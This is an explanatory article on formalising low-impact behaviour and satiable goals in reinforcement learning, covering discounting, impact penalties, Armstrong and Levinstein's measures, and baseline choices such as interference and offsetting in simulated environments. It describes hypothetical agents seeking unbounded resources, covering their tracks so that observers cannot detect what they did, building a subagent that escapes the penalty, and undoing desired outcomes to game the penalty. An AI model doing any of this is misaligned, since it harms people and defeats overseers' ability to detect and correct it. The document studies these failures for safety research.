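# Formalising low-impact behaviour and satiable goals in reinforcement learning agents

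## What low impact and satiable goals are meant to prevent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to outcomes to represent what they want, but it rarely covers everything they want. An agent that pursues its reward well may therefore damage things the reward leaves out, or gather far more money, machinery or control than the task requires. Researchers study low-impact behaviour and satiable goals to find formal ways to prevent this, so that an agent does its task and otherwise leaves the world mostly unchanged. A satiable goal can be fully or almost fully met with modest resources, after which extra resources bring the agent little or no further reward.

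### How an agent ranks its actions

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, an agent is always in some state, which describes its situation, such as where a robot stands and whether the vase beside it is whole. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero. The transition to the new state can be random. In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) write it as a function T(s, a), which gives the probability of each possible next state when the agent takes action a in state s. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and learning is the search for a policy that brings in a lot of reward.

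A reward that comes late usually counts for less than one that comes soon. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much less: each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ once more. If r₁ is the reward that arrives after one step, r₂ the reward after two, and so on, the discounted return is

G = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Many textbooks leave the first reward undiscounted, which divides every return by γ without changing how the returns rank. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent uses the expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities.

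The Q-value of an action in a given state, written Q\*(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that knows its Q-values does not need to plan ahead, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Several measures of impact are based on Q-values, because Q-values reflect what an agent can still achieve.

A small example shows the machinery at work. A robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel and nothing for anything else. The short route takes 2 steps and breaks a vase. The long route takes 4 steps and leaves the vase alone, and the first step commits the robot to one route or the other. At γ = 0.95 the short route has a Q-value of 0.95² = 0.9025 and the long route one of 0.95⁴ = 0.8145, so the robot breaks the vase. The difference between the two is 0.088, and only a charge above that sum makes the long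 route the better choice:

| Route | Steps | Vase | Return with no charge | With a charge of 0.05 for the vase | With a charge of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | broken | 0.9025 | 0.8525 | 0.8025 |
| Long | 4 | whole | 0.8145 | 0.8145 | 0.8145 |

The designer subtracts this penalty once from the return, without discounting. If the designer instead entered it as a negative reward on the first step, discounting would shrink it, so its size would have to exceed 0.0926 to have the same effect.

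The robot prefers the route that breaks the vase only because it is two steps shorter and later rewards are discounted. The reward itself does not favour a broken vase, so with γ = 1 both routes would return exactly 1 and the robot would have no reason to prefer either.

### Two ways a reward can fail

The first failure is a reward that omits things people care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can penalise breaking it. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every such disruption. A reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption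 elsewhere for a tiny gain on its task. The paper also argues that such side effects (changes that the task did not require and the reward does not mention) are likely to do harm on average. The present state of a room or a city may already reflect what people prefer, so an unplanned change tends to make it worse.

A designer could keep adding prohibitions to the list. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small simulated tests for learning agents, cites work by Weld and Etzioni from 1994 as an example of explicit safety constraints, and calls the method laborious, brittle and unlikely to scale. One problem is that a more capable agent needs a longer list. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of filtering spam from an email account. A weak program will sort messages, but a very powerful one could meet the goal by shutting down the internet.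 Likewise, an AI told to cure a woman's cancer could kill her and destroy every cell in her body, including the cancerous ones. A designer who forbids killing people must then also forbid imprisoning them and making them unhappy or less free.

The second failure can occur even when the designer has not forgotten anything, such as a vase, because an agent with an open-ended reward can get more of it by gaining power, whatever the task. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) presents both problems using a 2014 passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell says that human values are very hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire physical and computational resources, because both help it with its assigned task. In the paper's own example, a system is asked for a plan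 to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. A plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies would be welcome, but a plan to multiply robotic laboratories until they harm the biosphere would not, even though it might find the cure sooner.

Suppose the parcel robot now earns 1 for every parcel, delivers one per step, and never runs out of parcels. Its return is γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ), or 19 at γ = 0.95. If it can instead spend ten steps delivering nothing while it acquires a second robot, and the pair then deliver two parcels per step, the return rises to 2 × 0.95¹⁰ × 19, or about 22.8. The return would still be higher than 19 if acquiring the second robot took up to 13 steps. If each further doubling of the fleet also takes ten steps, each one multiplies the return by about 1.2. A plan with one more doubling always beats the plan without it, so no plan is best,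 and an agent that kept choosing the better plan would go on acquiring robots and never deliver a parcel. Real fleets run into limits long before that, but the agent still has a reason to acquire extra machines as long as the reward has no ceiling and the machines raise it quickly enough.

The original robot, with its single parcel, has no such reason. Ten steps of preparation would cut its return from 0.9025 to 0.95¹², which is 0.54, and a second robot would add nothing. But a ceiling on the reward is not complete protection, because an agent can rarely be certain that it has reached the ceiling. *Low impact*, an article on Arbital, a website largely about AI alignment, recalls the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep overfilling a cauldron. They may continue because each extra bucket makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full.

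Designers have four remedies, which they can combine. They can subtract an impact penalty from the reward, with a larger penalty the more the agent changes the world. They can make the goal satiable, so that extra resources soon stop increasing the reward. They can have the agent choose a less than optimal action, because the most extreme plans often score highest. Or they can shorten the agent's horizon by lowering the discount factor γ until distant rewards hardly count and long preparations for gaining power are not worthwhile.

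These remedies address different problems. The single-parcel robot already has a satiable goal, since one delivery gives it all the available reward, but it still breaks the vase. Heavier discounting makes the vase harder to protect. At γ = 0.7 the short route returns 0.49 and the long one 0.24, so the penalty needed to save the vase rises from 0.088 to 0.25. An impact penalty directly addresses the reward's omission of the vase, provided that it counts the breakage and is large enough. The other three remedies mainly address the open-ended pursuit of power.

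### Origins of the idea

Stuart Armstrong, who later worked on the subject at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the first detailed proposals in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), a post on the online forum LessWrong that asked readers for mathematical help. He observed that if a very powerful AI pursues a goal without restraint, that goal is the most important fact about the future. If an AI has reduced impact, knowing its goal should not matter much, and the world should look about the same as if nobody had built it. He gave the example of an AI whose reward rises with each paperclip up to a thousand and then stays flat, with a penalty subtracted for changing the world. This example combines two of the four remedies, the bounded reward and the impact penalty. Armstrong had also considered a third, an AI that settles for good enough, but thought it unlikely to work.

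Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, immediately objected in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He argued that an AI with a huge penalty to minimise would exert enormous power over the world to minimise it. Another commenter replied that if the reward lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing incurs no penalty, the AI will never choose a plan whose expected penalty exceeds 1, because doing nothing would score better. Likewise, the parcel robot can earn at most 0.9025, so it would stand still rather than choose a plan with a larger penalty. The remaining task is to define a penalty that is reliably at least 1 for a drastic plan and much smaller for a useful one. Yudkowsky's further objections were about this definition, since even a sneeze can eventually alter the weather.

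Armstrong continued the work with *Reduced impact AI* (2013), which considers how such an AI might safely help aim a giant laser at an approaching comet. Armstrong and Levinstein's 2015 report defines impact as the difference between a world where the AI is switched on and one where it was never switched on.

The idea reached mainstream machine learning in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley listed avoiding side effects as one of five research problems. They suggested an "impact regularizer", a penalty on change to the environment. They meant it to steer the agent towards ways of doing its task that have few side effects, or to hold it to a fixed budget of impact, but not to prevent it from having any effect at all.

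Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, gave the field its other stock example. A task-based AGI is a hypothetical general AI that carries out limited jobs for its users and makes no long-term plans of its own. In the example, its job is to paint all the cars on Earth pink, and the difficulty is getting it to do only that. It should not fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, paint everything pink in case something turns out to be a car, use cheaper white paint under a pink light, or build self-replicating nanomachines that carry on after the last car is done. Yudkowsky also wanted it to take control of only the resources the painting needs, and to ask before acquiring them. The example covers both failures, since the nanomachines are a side effect and the universe of tiny cars results from an open-ended goal.

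### Why low impact looked easier than human values

Advocates of low impact hoped to get much of the safety that would come from teaching an agent what people value, without having to do that work. Arbital's article describes the world as a long list of variables, and harm as changing some of them in ways that people would regret. Specifying which variables matter and which changes are bad would take a great deal of detail about human concerns, and a small mistake could be disastrous. An agent that disturbs as few variables as possible doesn't need that specification. The hope was that "big impact" has a simple core, unlike "bad impact", and that an agent that avoids big impacts will therefore avoid the big bad ones.

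A general penalty on change is also safer than a list of forbidden effects when the designer overlooks something. The list covers only the effects its author thought of, and an agent that gains a new ability may find others. The penalty covers unlisted effects by default, and the designer then has to allow the changes the task requires. That may be easier because, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, people often have a much clearer idea of the good they want from an AI than of all the harm it might do.

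Amodei and colleagues added the practical argument that a side-effect penalty an agent has learned on one task might carry over to the next, because side effects are more similar across tasks than the tasks themselves are. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

Low impact can be useful without being a complete solution to safety. Armstrong wanted it because it would give people time to correct errors. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* lists uses that include testing AIs that might turn out to be extremely dangerous and designing early systems with a limited function. Neither use requires the designer to have a complete theory of human values first.

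Some researchers doubt that the shortcut exists. Victoria Krakovna, who has designed impact measures, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of what humans value. Paul Christiano, one of Amodei's co-authors, accepted the aim, but in his comments on Yudkowsky's list of problems he preferred to have people reject plans with huge side effects and let the agent learn from the rejections. A commenter on *Low impact* also argued for learning. Suppose that 1 per cent of big changes matter to people. A competent learner that can grasp the idea of a big change will then predict people's objections at least as well as a rule that gives every big change a 1 per cent chance of mattering. The designer therefore gains little by defining "big" by hand.

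The same exchange includes two arguments for defining low impact explicitly. The earliest powerful systems may be too limited for their designers to assume that they can learn the concept from examples. Also, a designer who understands the agent's definition of low impact can work out how the agent will behave once it has new options, whereas a concept learned from examples may fail in an unusual case that the examples didn't cover.

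## Defining low impact as the difference the agent makes to the world

An explicit definition of low impact has to measure how much the agent changes the world, using a number the agent can estimate before it acts. Armstrong and Levinstein offer four families of such definitions in a paper written in 2015 and posted in 2017.

### The reward and the comparison

The agent in their framework maximises

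U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R is the impact penalty and μ is the penalty weight, which other researchers often write as λ. R has no upper limit. But u has one, and Armstrong and Levinstein want a score near that limit to be fairly easy to reach. Armstrong's paperclip maker, whose reward stops rising at a thousand clips, shows why. Suppose a thousand clips give u = 1 and a modest plan makes 990, for u = 0.99. A plan that seizes a steel industry to be sure of the last ten clips can add at most 0.01 to u, so any extra penalty above 0.01 rules it out. If the modest plan made only 100 clips, the drastic one could add up to 0.9, and the extra penalty would have to be 90 times as large.

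In all four families, the baseline is the world where the agent never starts. For the agent to assign probabilities to that world, there must be some chance of it, so the designers send the starting signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting it. X is the event that the signal arrives and the agent starts, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The agent compares its forecast of the future given X with its forecast given ¬X. The designers can make ¬X as rare as they like, because a forecast conditional on an event does not depend on how likely the event is. *The mathematics of reduced impact* changes this setup slightly. A "master" AI takes a single action, writing the source code of a "disciple", and the wire carries that code.

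One complication is that if the agent failed to start, its engineers would probably try again, so the ¬X world would soon contain a running agent too. Armstrong and Levinstein mention other techniques for handling this but do not develop them. Another is that people might react to the mere news that the agent is running, so the paper recommends a sealed box that hides whether it is on. The box is meant to remove differences between the two worlds that don't depend on the agent's decisions, while the penalty is meant to contain the agent.

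### Why every action changes everything

A literal comparison of the two worlds is useless, because running the agent moves particles that disturb others, and the differences compound. Arbital gives the example of a twitching thumb, whose gravitational ripples eventually exert a tiny force on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. If the penalty counted every altered particle, all actions would incur the same maximum penalty and the agent would choose as if it had none. Designers might not notice this in testing, because a weak agent has a simple model of the world in which most actions leave most things unchanged. The penalty works as intended until the agent learns enough physics to predict that every action affects everything.

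The size of an outcome is not a good guide to impact either. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. He votes for the eventual winner partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits, and the election is so close that his vote decides it. They argue that the breakfast should still count as low impact, since many minor events could have swung such an election. So they count only changes that the agent can predict. If the agent gives each candidate a 50 per cent chance whatever it serves, the breakfast adds nothing to R.

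*The mathematics of reduced impact* specifies that the agent should make both forecasts first and then subtract one from the other. Each stretch of coast has the same chance of a hurricane in both forecasts, so the difference is close to zero. If the agent instead estimated how much the two actual futures will differ, it would always get a large number, because it knows that its activity will probably move a hurricane somewhere, even though it doesn't know where.

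Yudkowsky did not think this solved the problem, and a long argument followed in the comments. The commenter who had defended Armstrong's scheme compared a hurricane to an outcome that depends on whether an odd or even number of a million events occur. If even one of those events is a fair coin toss, changing another leaves the chance of a hurricane at exactly 50 per cent. Another commenter replied with a case where the effect is predictable. Someone asks an AI whether a certain program ever halts. The answer amounts to a proof of a theorem, which leads to new applied physics and then to a new way of producing energy. An AI that foresees this will count answering "yes" as an enormous impact, and refusing to answer may be no better, since the refusal hints at the answer's importance. Using forecasts therefore removes chaotic effects from the penalty, but a more capable agent can forecast more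 of its effects and so incurs a larger penalty for the same act.

### Grouping worlds by billions of variables

Even forecasts of complete worlds are not directly comparable. A complete description of a world includes whether the agent is running, so every world has zero probability given X or zero probability given ¬X. Armstrong and Levinstein get round this by "coarse-graining", which means sorting worlds into cells and treating all the worlds in a cell as the same. They choose a huge number of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values for all of these belong to the same cell. If V is the list of values that defines a cell, the penalty is the largest change in any cell's probability:

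R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

With only three cells, the calculation looks like this:

| Cell | Agent off | Mild plan | Change | Drastic plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| R | | | 0.02 | | 0.77 |

At μ = 2, the penalty is 0.04 for the mild plan and 1.54 for the drastic one. If the task is worth at most 1, only the mild plan can earn a reward larger than its penalty.

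The real scheme needs far more cells because a short list of variables is easy to satisfy. Armstrong conceded in 2012 that a disciple AI could in theory take over the cosmos while leaving every country's GDP about where it would have been. Each extra variable excludes more such plans, but the number of cells grows exponentially, and forty yes-or-no variables give about a trillion. The aim is to stop the agent before it starts taking over, since an agent that already controlled the world could set the variables however it liked.

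These variables have a practical advantage over human values because they can be defined loosely. "The Shanghai closing numbers" can mean whatever signal comes down a particular wire. In worlds without a stock exchange, the wire carries noise, which sorts those worlds into cells just as well. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the agent estimates the probabilities itself. The designers must exclude any variable too closely tied to X. For example, the agent's own electricity use would reveal X, but a whole country's use probably would not.

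The maximum has a serious flaw when there are many cells instead of three. Suppose a trillion cells are equally likely when the agent is off, and a plan moves all the probability to a trillion other equally likely cells. No cell's probability changes by more than a trillionth, so R is 10⁻¹², even though none of the original cells is still possible. Increasing μ doesn't help, because a trivial act that rules out one original cell and doubles the chance of another also has an R of 10⁻¹² and therefore always gets the same penalty. With so many cells, R is large only if the agent makes one particular cell much more likely. An agent that forced the world into a single state would incur a penalty of almost μ, but one that wrecked the world might incur almost nothing if it left the air pressure and the other variables as unpredictable as before.

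Total variation distance does not have this flaw. It adds up the changes over all cells and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

The total variation is the share of the probability that the plan has moved. In the three-cell example it is 0.02 for the mild plan and 0.77 for the drastic one. These values match the maximum because a single cell accounts for all of the loss in the mild plan and all of the gain in the drastic one. In the trillion-cell example it is 1, the highest possible value, for the upheaval and 10⁻¹² for the trivial act. The 2012 post summed the absolute differences over all cells, which gives twice the total variation, so the later paper's formula is a step backwards in this respect. Armstrong and Levinstein do allow that "softer" versions of the maximum might work.

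Total variation has a separate problem when there are many variables. Suppose there are a million independent yes-or-no variables, each with a 50 per cent chance of yes, and a plan raises every chance to 50.1 per cent. The total variation is about 0.68. With a billion variables it is practically 1, so a plan that slightly affects many things incurs the same penalty as a conquest. Naiff and Goel avoid both problems by taking the largest change in any single variable and averaging over the possible outcomes. However, their version needs a common scale, so someone has to decide how many points on the stock exchange equal a given change in air pressure.

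That scale cannot be based on physical size. Naiff and Goel recount Armstrong's argument, in which an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that the planets' orbits will shift noticeably within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. People therefore have to choose and scale the variables with human concerns in mind, which is some of the work that low impact was supposed to avoid.

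### How much it matters that the agent is on

Armstrong and Levinstein's next proposal brings those concerns in directly. If an agent has low impact, then learning whether it is on should tell people little about anything they might care about. The paper takes a large set 𝒰 of utility functions, each of which scores possible futures by a different standard, and a large set ℱ of facts about the world. The penalty is the biggest difference that X makes to any expected score, given any selection S of the facts:

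R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|, over all u′ in 𝒰 and S in ℱ

R conditions on facts because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose u′ scores a town's prosperity from 0 to 1, and the mayor has an even chance of re-election. A plan that raises the score by 0.4 if the mayor wins and lowers it by 0.4 if the mayor loses doesn't change the expected score. Given that the mayor wins, the difference is 0.4, so R is at least 0.4. This makes the penalty strict, possibly too strict, because with enough facts to choose from, even a harmless act may make a large difference under some far-fetched combination of them.

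Someone also has to choose the utility functions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI or another superintelligence could select a class likely to include everything humans may care about, and that designers could then add a variety of others to cover gaps. The designers would have to remove any function that scores X itself. The suggestion relies only loosely on a powerful system's understanding of human values, because the set must include the right functions but nobody has to identify them.

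A variant in Armstrong's 2012 post compares the importance of different facts. In an ordinary year, the name of the next US president matters more than whether a complicated combination of lights and sounds could hack the human mind. If a superintelligent AI planned to take over that year, the order would be reversed, because everyone would be dead before the election and the AI could exploit the weakness. A penalty on such reversals would force an AI attempting a takeover to use only facts that were going to be important anyway. But Armstrong had no clear way to measure importance. To an agent that tracked every particle, the species of a plant in his garden would be as important as the president, since within eight minutes it would affect the positions of atoms in the sun.

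### Leaving no trace

Another way to define low impact is by the evidence an agent leaves behind. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a nineteenth-century Londoner. If nobody today can tell from all the available evidence whether this person existed, the person probably had very little impact. By analogy, an agent has low impact if an investigator could not tell from the state of the world at some later date, perhaps 50 years on, whether the agent had existed.

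The investigator in the definition is an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, and the agent estimates what that reasoner would conclude. Given all the data, an ideal reasoner might detect any agent, however careful, so the paper bases its measure on how much of the data the reasoner would need. The reasoner receives a random fraction ρ of everything there is to know about the later world, and R is the smallest ρ at which the evidence favours one hypothesis, agent on or agent off, by an expected ratio of more than 10 to 1. Armstrong (2014), in *Reduced impact in practice*, described an earlier version of this random sampling, which he worked out with Yudkowsky.

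As the paper defines it, R is smaller for plans with more impact, so it can't serve as the penalty. A plan that covers the planet in factories might be detectable from a hundred-thousandth of the data, which gives it an R of 0.00001, while a plan that hardly disturbs anything might have an R of 0.4. U = u − μR would therefore penalise the low-impact plan more. The sign has to be reversed, so that U = u + μR, or equivalently the penalty has to be 1 − R, which is 0.99999 for the factories and 0.6 for the low-impact plan. This corrected penalty cannot exceed 1, contrary to the general framework, so μ must be larger than anything the agent could gain on its task by being conspicuous.

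Looking only at one later date also ignores what happens before it. A reader of *Reduced impact AI*, the 2013 post that introduced the idea, objected that an advanced AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Another reader answered that the AI would have to hide this from an intelligence greater than itself, by returning materials to where they would have been, recreating 49 years of art and engineering, and making new people with false memories of a long existence. This sort of cover-up sounds prohibitively hard after a world takeover, but much easier after a smaller harm that leaves few records. The definition also rewards an agent for covering its tracks, which would make the agent harder to supervise. Because the agent calculates R with its own probability estimates, it could change its penalty if it could modify those estimates.

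### Comparing the shape of two forecasts

Armstrong and Levinstein's last family of impact measures does not require choosing variables, utility functions or dates. Without a powerful AI, the future is uncertain and the forecast spreads over a great many possible worlds, whereas an unrestrained AI would optimise the future so heavily that the forecast concentrates around the AI's goal. The agent could therefore compare general features of the two forecasts, such as their variance or the number and height of their peaks, without matching up individual worlds.

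The weakness is that two forecasts can have the same shape but very different content. Suppose humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the century with the agent off and a 1 per cent chance with it on. Both forecasts give one outcome a 99 per cent chance and the other 1 per cent, so their peaks are the same height. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an AI might produce a forecast that is formally similar to the baseline but in practice highly optimised for its goal.

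The standard tool for comparing two probability distributions P and Q, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, fails completely here. Its formula is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

Let P be the forecast with the agent off and Q the forecast with it on. Every world in which the agent stays off has zero probability under Q, so the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. This happens whether the agent makes one paperclip or colonises the galaxy, so the divergence does not distinguish them. The problem comes from comparing complete worlds. Over the three cells of the earlier table, with the forecasts swapped so that P is the agent-on forecast, the divergence using natural logarithms is about 0.0008 for the mild plan and 1.43 for the drastic one.

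Armstrong and Levinstein suggest bounded Bregman divergences instead, which stay finite, but leave open whether any would work. One simple example is the sum of squared differences, Σ (P − Q)². No complete world has a positive probability in both forecasts, so this reduces to ΣP² + ΣQ². The sum is close to zero when both forecasts spread over many worlds, and greater than 1 when the agent forces a single outcome. It would therefore penalise an agent for narrowing the future, but not for ruining it while leaving it just as uncertain.

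### Letting the wanted effects through

A penalty on all change also discourages the change people want. Deflecting an asteroid that would have hit the Earth makes a very large difference to the world, so any of these penalties gives an agent a reason not to do it. Armstrong and Levinstein consider lowering μ until the agent acts, but warn that there may be no safe setting between doing nothing and doing harm. The designer also can't simply exempt everything that follows from success. Arbital gives the example of an agent whose task is to paint cars pink. The exemption would cover people noticing that their cars are pink, but if the paint consists of self-replicating nanomachines, it would also cover their further spread. Armstrong and Levinstein look for narrower exemptions.

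One is to exempt the agent's message. The designers call it O and compare the worlds with and without the agent on the assumption that both contain O:

R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

For the comparison to make sense, O must be possible when the agent is off, so a backup system sends a random message in that case. This message would almost never match the agent's, but the probability only has to be above zero. The agent then incurs no penalty for the consequences of what it writes, and a full penalty for anything else it does, such as copying itself to other computers. This confines the danger to the message but doesn't reduce it, because if the message persuades its readers to build something catastrophic, the catastrophe occurs in both worlds and R stays at zero.

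The designers can instead exempt a result. Suppose they want stock market advice, and promise to announce that "the AI's advice was good" if their fortune has grown tenfold in a year. They put this announcement, A, in place of O. The world in which the agent advises them and they get rich must now resemble the world in which a random message made them rich by luck. An agent that achieved the result by sabotaging rival companies would create a different world and incur a penalty. In the paper's cleaner version, the agent picks one of a thousand stocks, or a random draw picks one if the agent is off, and A is the announcement that the chosen stock beat all the others. With the agent off, A has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Armstrong and Levinstein call the agent a "probability pump" because it raises the probability of something that might have happened anyway.

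This arrangement becomes unsafe when success without the agent is too improbable. Suppose people make the announcement by mistake or fraud 1 time in 10,000. If the chance of real success is 1 in 1,000, about 91 per cent of the agent-off worlds that contain the announcement also contain a real success. If the chance is one in a billion, only about 1 in 100,000 of them do, so the agent is comparing its effects with worlds where the announcement is almost always mistaken or fraudulent. The method therefore suits tasks that could be accomplished by luck, and is poorly suited to finding a cure that nobody would otherwise find. The designers must also not make the announcement itself the goal, because an agent with only that goal could find other ways to bring it about.

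The best-known device comes from *High impact from low impact*, a 2015 LessWrong post, and uses two agents, which the paper calls Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid. The laser needs correct x- and y-coordinates to hit. Alice must supply the x-coordinate, but its reward counts only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser has no correct y-coordinate and will miss, so Alice can supply the correct x-coordinate while changing almost nothing. Bob's reward likewise counts only worlds in which Alice is off, so Bob can supply the y-coordinate. Both agents are almost certainly on, and the laser hits. The device deliberately uses the fact that several agents can each have a low impact but together have a large one, an effect that is dangerous elsewhere.

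One reader of the post pointed out that the y-coordinate might reach the laser by some other route. If R is the total variation distance and the chance of this is ε, the right x-coordinate incurs a penalty of about με, because it saves the Earth with probability ε. If a correct answer is worth 1 to Alice, it will answer only when ε is below 1/μ, or 1 per cent at μ = 100. Another reader noted that Alice plans for a world in which the asteroid strikes, so it might start a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware. If it sold only to people who would not withdraw their money before the impact, then by its own calculation nobody would lose anything. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's 2017 announcement, *Paper on reduced impact ideas*, argued that the coordinate itself can be dangerous if the AI has to work out the physics for itself, because the "correct" number might exploit some way of influencing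 the world that the designers never intended. If the designers already have a full mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, a system that only answers mathematical questions would be enough.

Most tasks do not divide as neatly as a pair of coordinates, but even a yes-or-no answer can be split between two agents. One agent answers an unrelated question that is too hard for humans and equally likely to have the answer yes or no. The other agent reports whether that answer matches the answer to the original question. Neither report alone gives any information about the original answer.

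The device also works only if the agents never find out about each other. If Alice and Bob are robots that can move around, each will see that the other is active but have to act as if it were not, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined. *High impact from low impact continued* describes what it calls a critical flaw, which affects even agents that stay put. Alice could meet its goal by building a robot that sends the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. The penalty covers only the case where Bob is off, so nothing restrains the robot when Bob is on, which is the actual situation. The post tentatively proposes requiring that a hypothetical superintelligence reading Alice's output could not deduce that Bob's status mattered to it.

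The paper considers letting the agent learn general concepts of low impact, such as not taking over the world, while the other agent is off, and then building a subagent that applies them everywhere. But a concept such as "nothing happens if the other agent is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" fits everything the agent sees while the other is off. People can see that this concept is artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude it formally. They compare it to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which is roughly green until a set date and blue afterwards. A further post, *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, tries to build the exclusion into the penalty by limiting how far the agent may shift the probabilities of "natural" variables and their natural parts. The laser in that post cuts the odds of a collision by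 a factor of only about ten, so that even a successful shot stays within the limit.

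## Choosing what the agent's effects are compared with

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the whole future with the agent running to the whole future without it. Since a reinforcement learning agent earns its reward step by step, designers usually apply the penalty step by step too. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into two parts that a designer can choose separately. The baseline is the state that the designer compares with the actual one, and the deviation measure turns the difference between them into a number. On each step the agent receives

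r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows the action, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at the same moment, d is the deviation measure and λ is the penalty weight. The best-known measures, relative reachability and attainable utility, compare what the agent could still achieve from each of the two states. A badly chosen baseline can spoil either of them.

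### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. It works well if nothing moves except the agent. Otherwise, the agent incurs a penalty for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019, *Conservative Agency*). The agent can lower this penalty by stopping the changes. Researchers call this behaviour interference.

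Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant, Sushi, to test for interference. A conveyor belt moves a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode (one run of the task). It can go straight there or knock the dish off the belt by stepping into its square on the way, and both routes take the same number of steps. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone. When the researchers added a starting-state penalty based on relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent knocked the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and the penalty counts that loss against the agent.

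Because the two routes earn the same reward, even a tiny penalty is enough to determine which one the agent takes. The follow-up paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), made the interfering route longer. An agent with a bonus for keeping future tasks possible, and no baseline, still took that route and interfered in every episode. With a baseline, which limited the bonus to tasks that would still have been possible had the agent done nothing, it never interfered. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

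The 2020 paper also gives an exact definition: an agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the penalty or bonus left, some policy scores higher than the default policy, such as doing nothing. The paper's smallest example has two states, which could stand for a dish on the belt (x₀) and an empty plate (x₁). Doing nothing leads from x₀ to x₁, and no action leads back. Suppose a future task is equally likely to require either state, and γ is 0.95. An agent that keeps the world in x₀ can complete the x₀ task at once and the x₁ task a step later, which is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975. If it lets the customer eat, it can complete only the x₁ task, which is worth 0.5. The agent stops interfering only if the x₁ task is at least 20 times as likely as the x₀ task.

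### Inaction since the start

The second baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. In the simulations, the agent does nothing by taking a no-op action, which has the same effect as switching it off for one step. In Sushi, the customer also eats the dish in this baseline, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting it happen, and it left the dish alone under every penalty that used this baseline. The general reason is that, at least in a world without chance events, an idle agent matches the baseline exactly and so incurs the lowest possible penalty, zero.

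The trouble begins when the task itself is to change what would have happened. In the Vase environment of Krakovna and colleagues, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the vase would have broken at step 5, and that a whole vase costs the agent 1 on each step from then on because the baseline contains a broken one. Ignoring discounting and any smaller penalties along the way:

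| What the agent does | Reward | Steps with a penalty | Total at 1 per step | Total at 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the vase off and stands still | 50 | 16 | 34 | 49.84 |
| Takes the vase off, then puts it back to break at step 8 | 50 | 3 | 47 | 49.97 |

The agent does better by collecting its reward and then letting the vase break. This is offsetting, where an agent undoes its own effects to bring the world closer to the baseline. A smaller penalty weight shrinks the advantage of offsetting but never removes it, because the agent loses nothing by putting the vase back. The researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and reported the best result, but several penalties with this baseline still scored zero.

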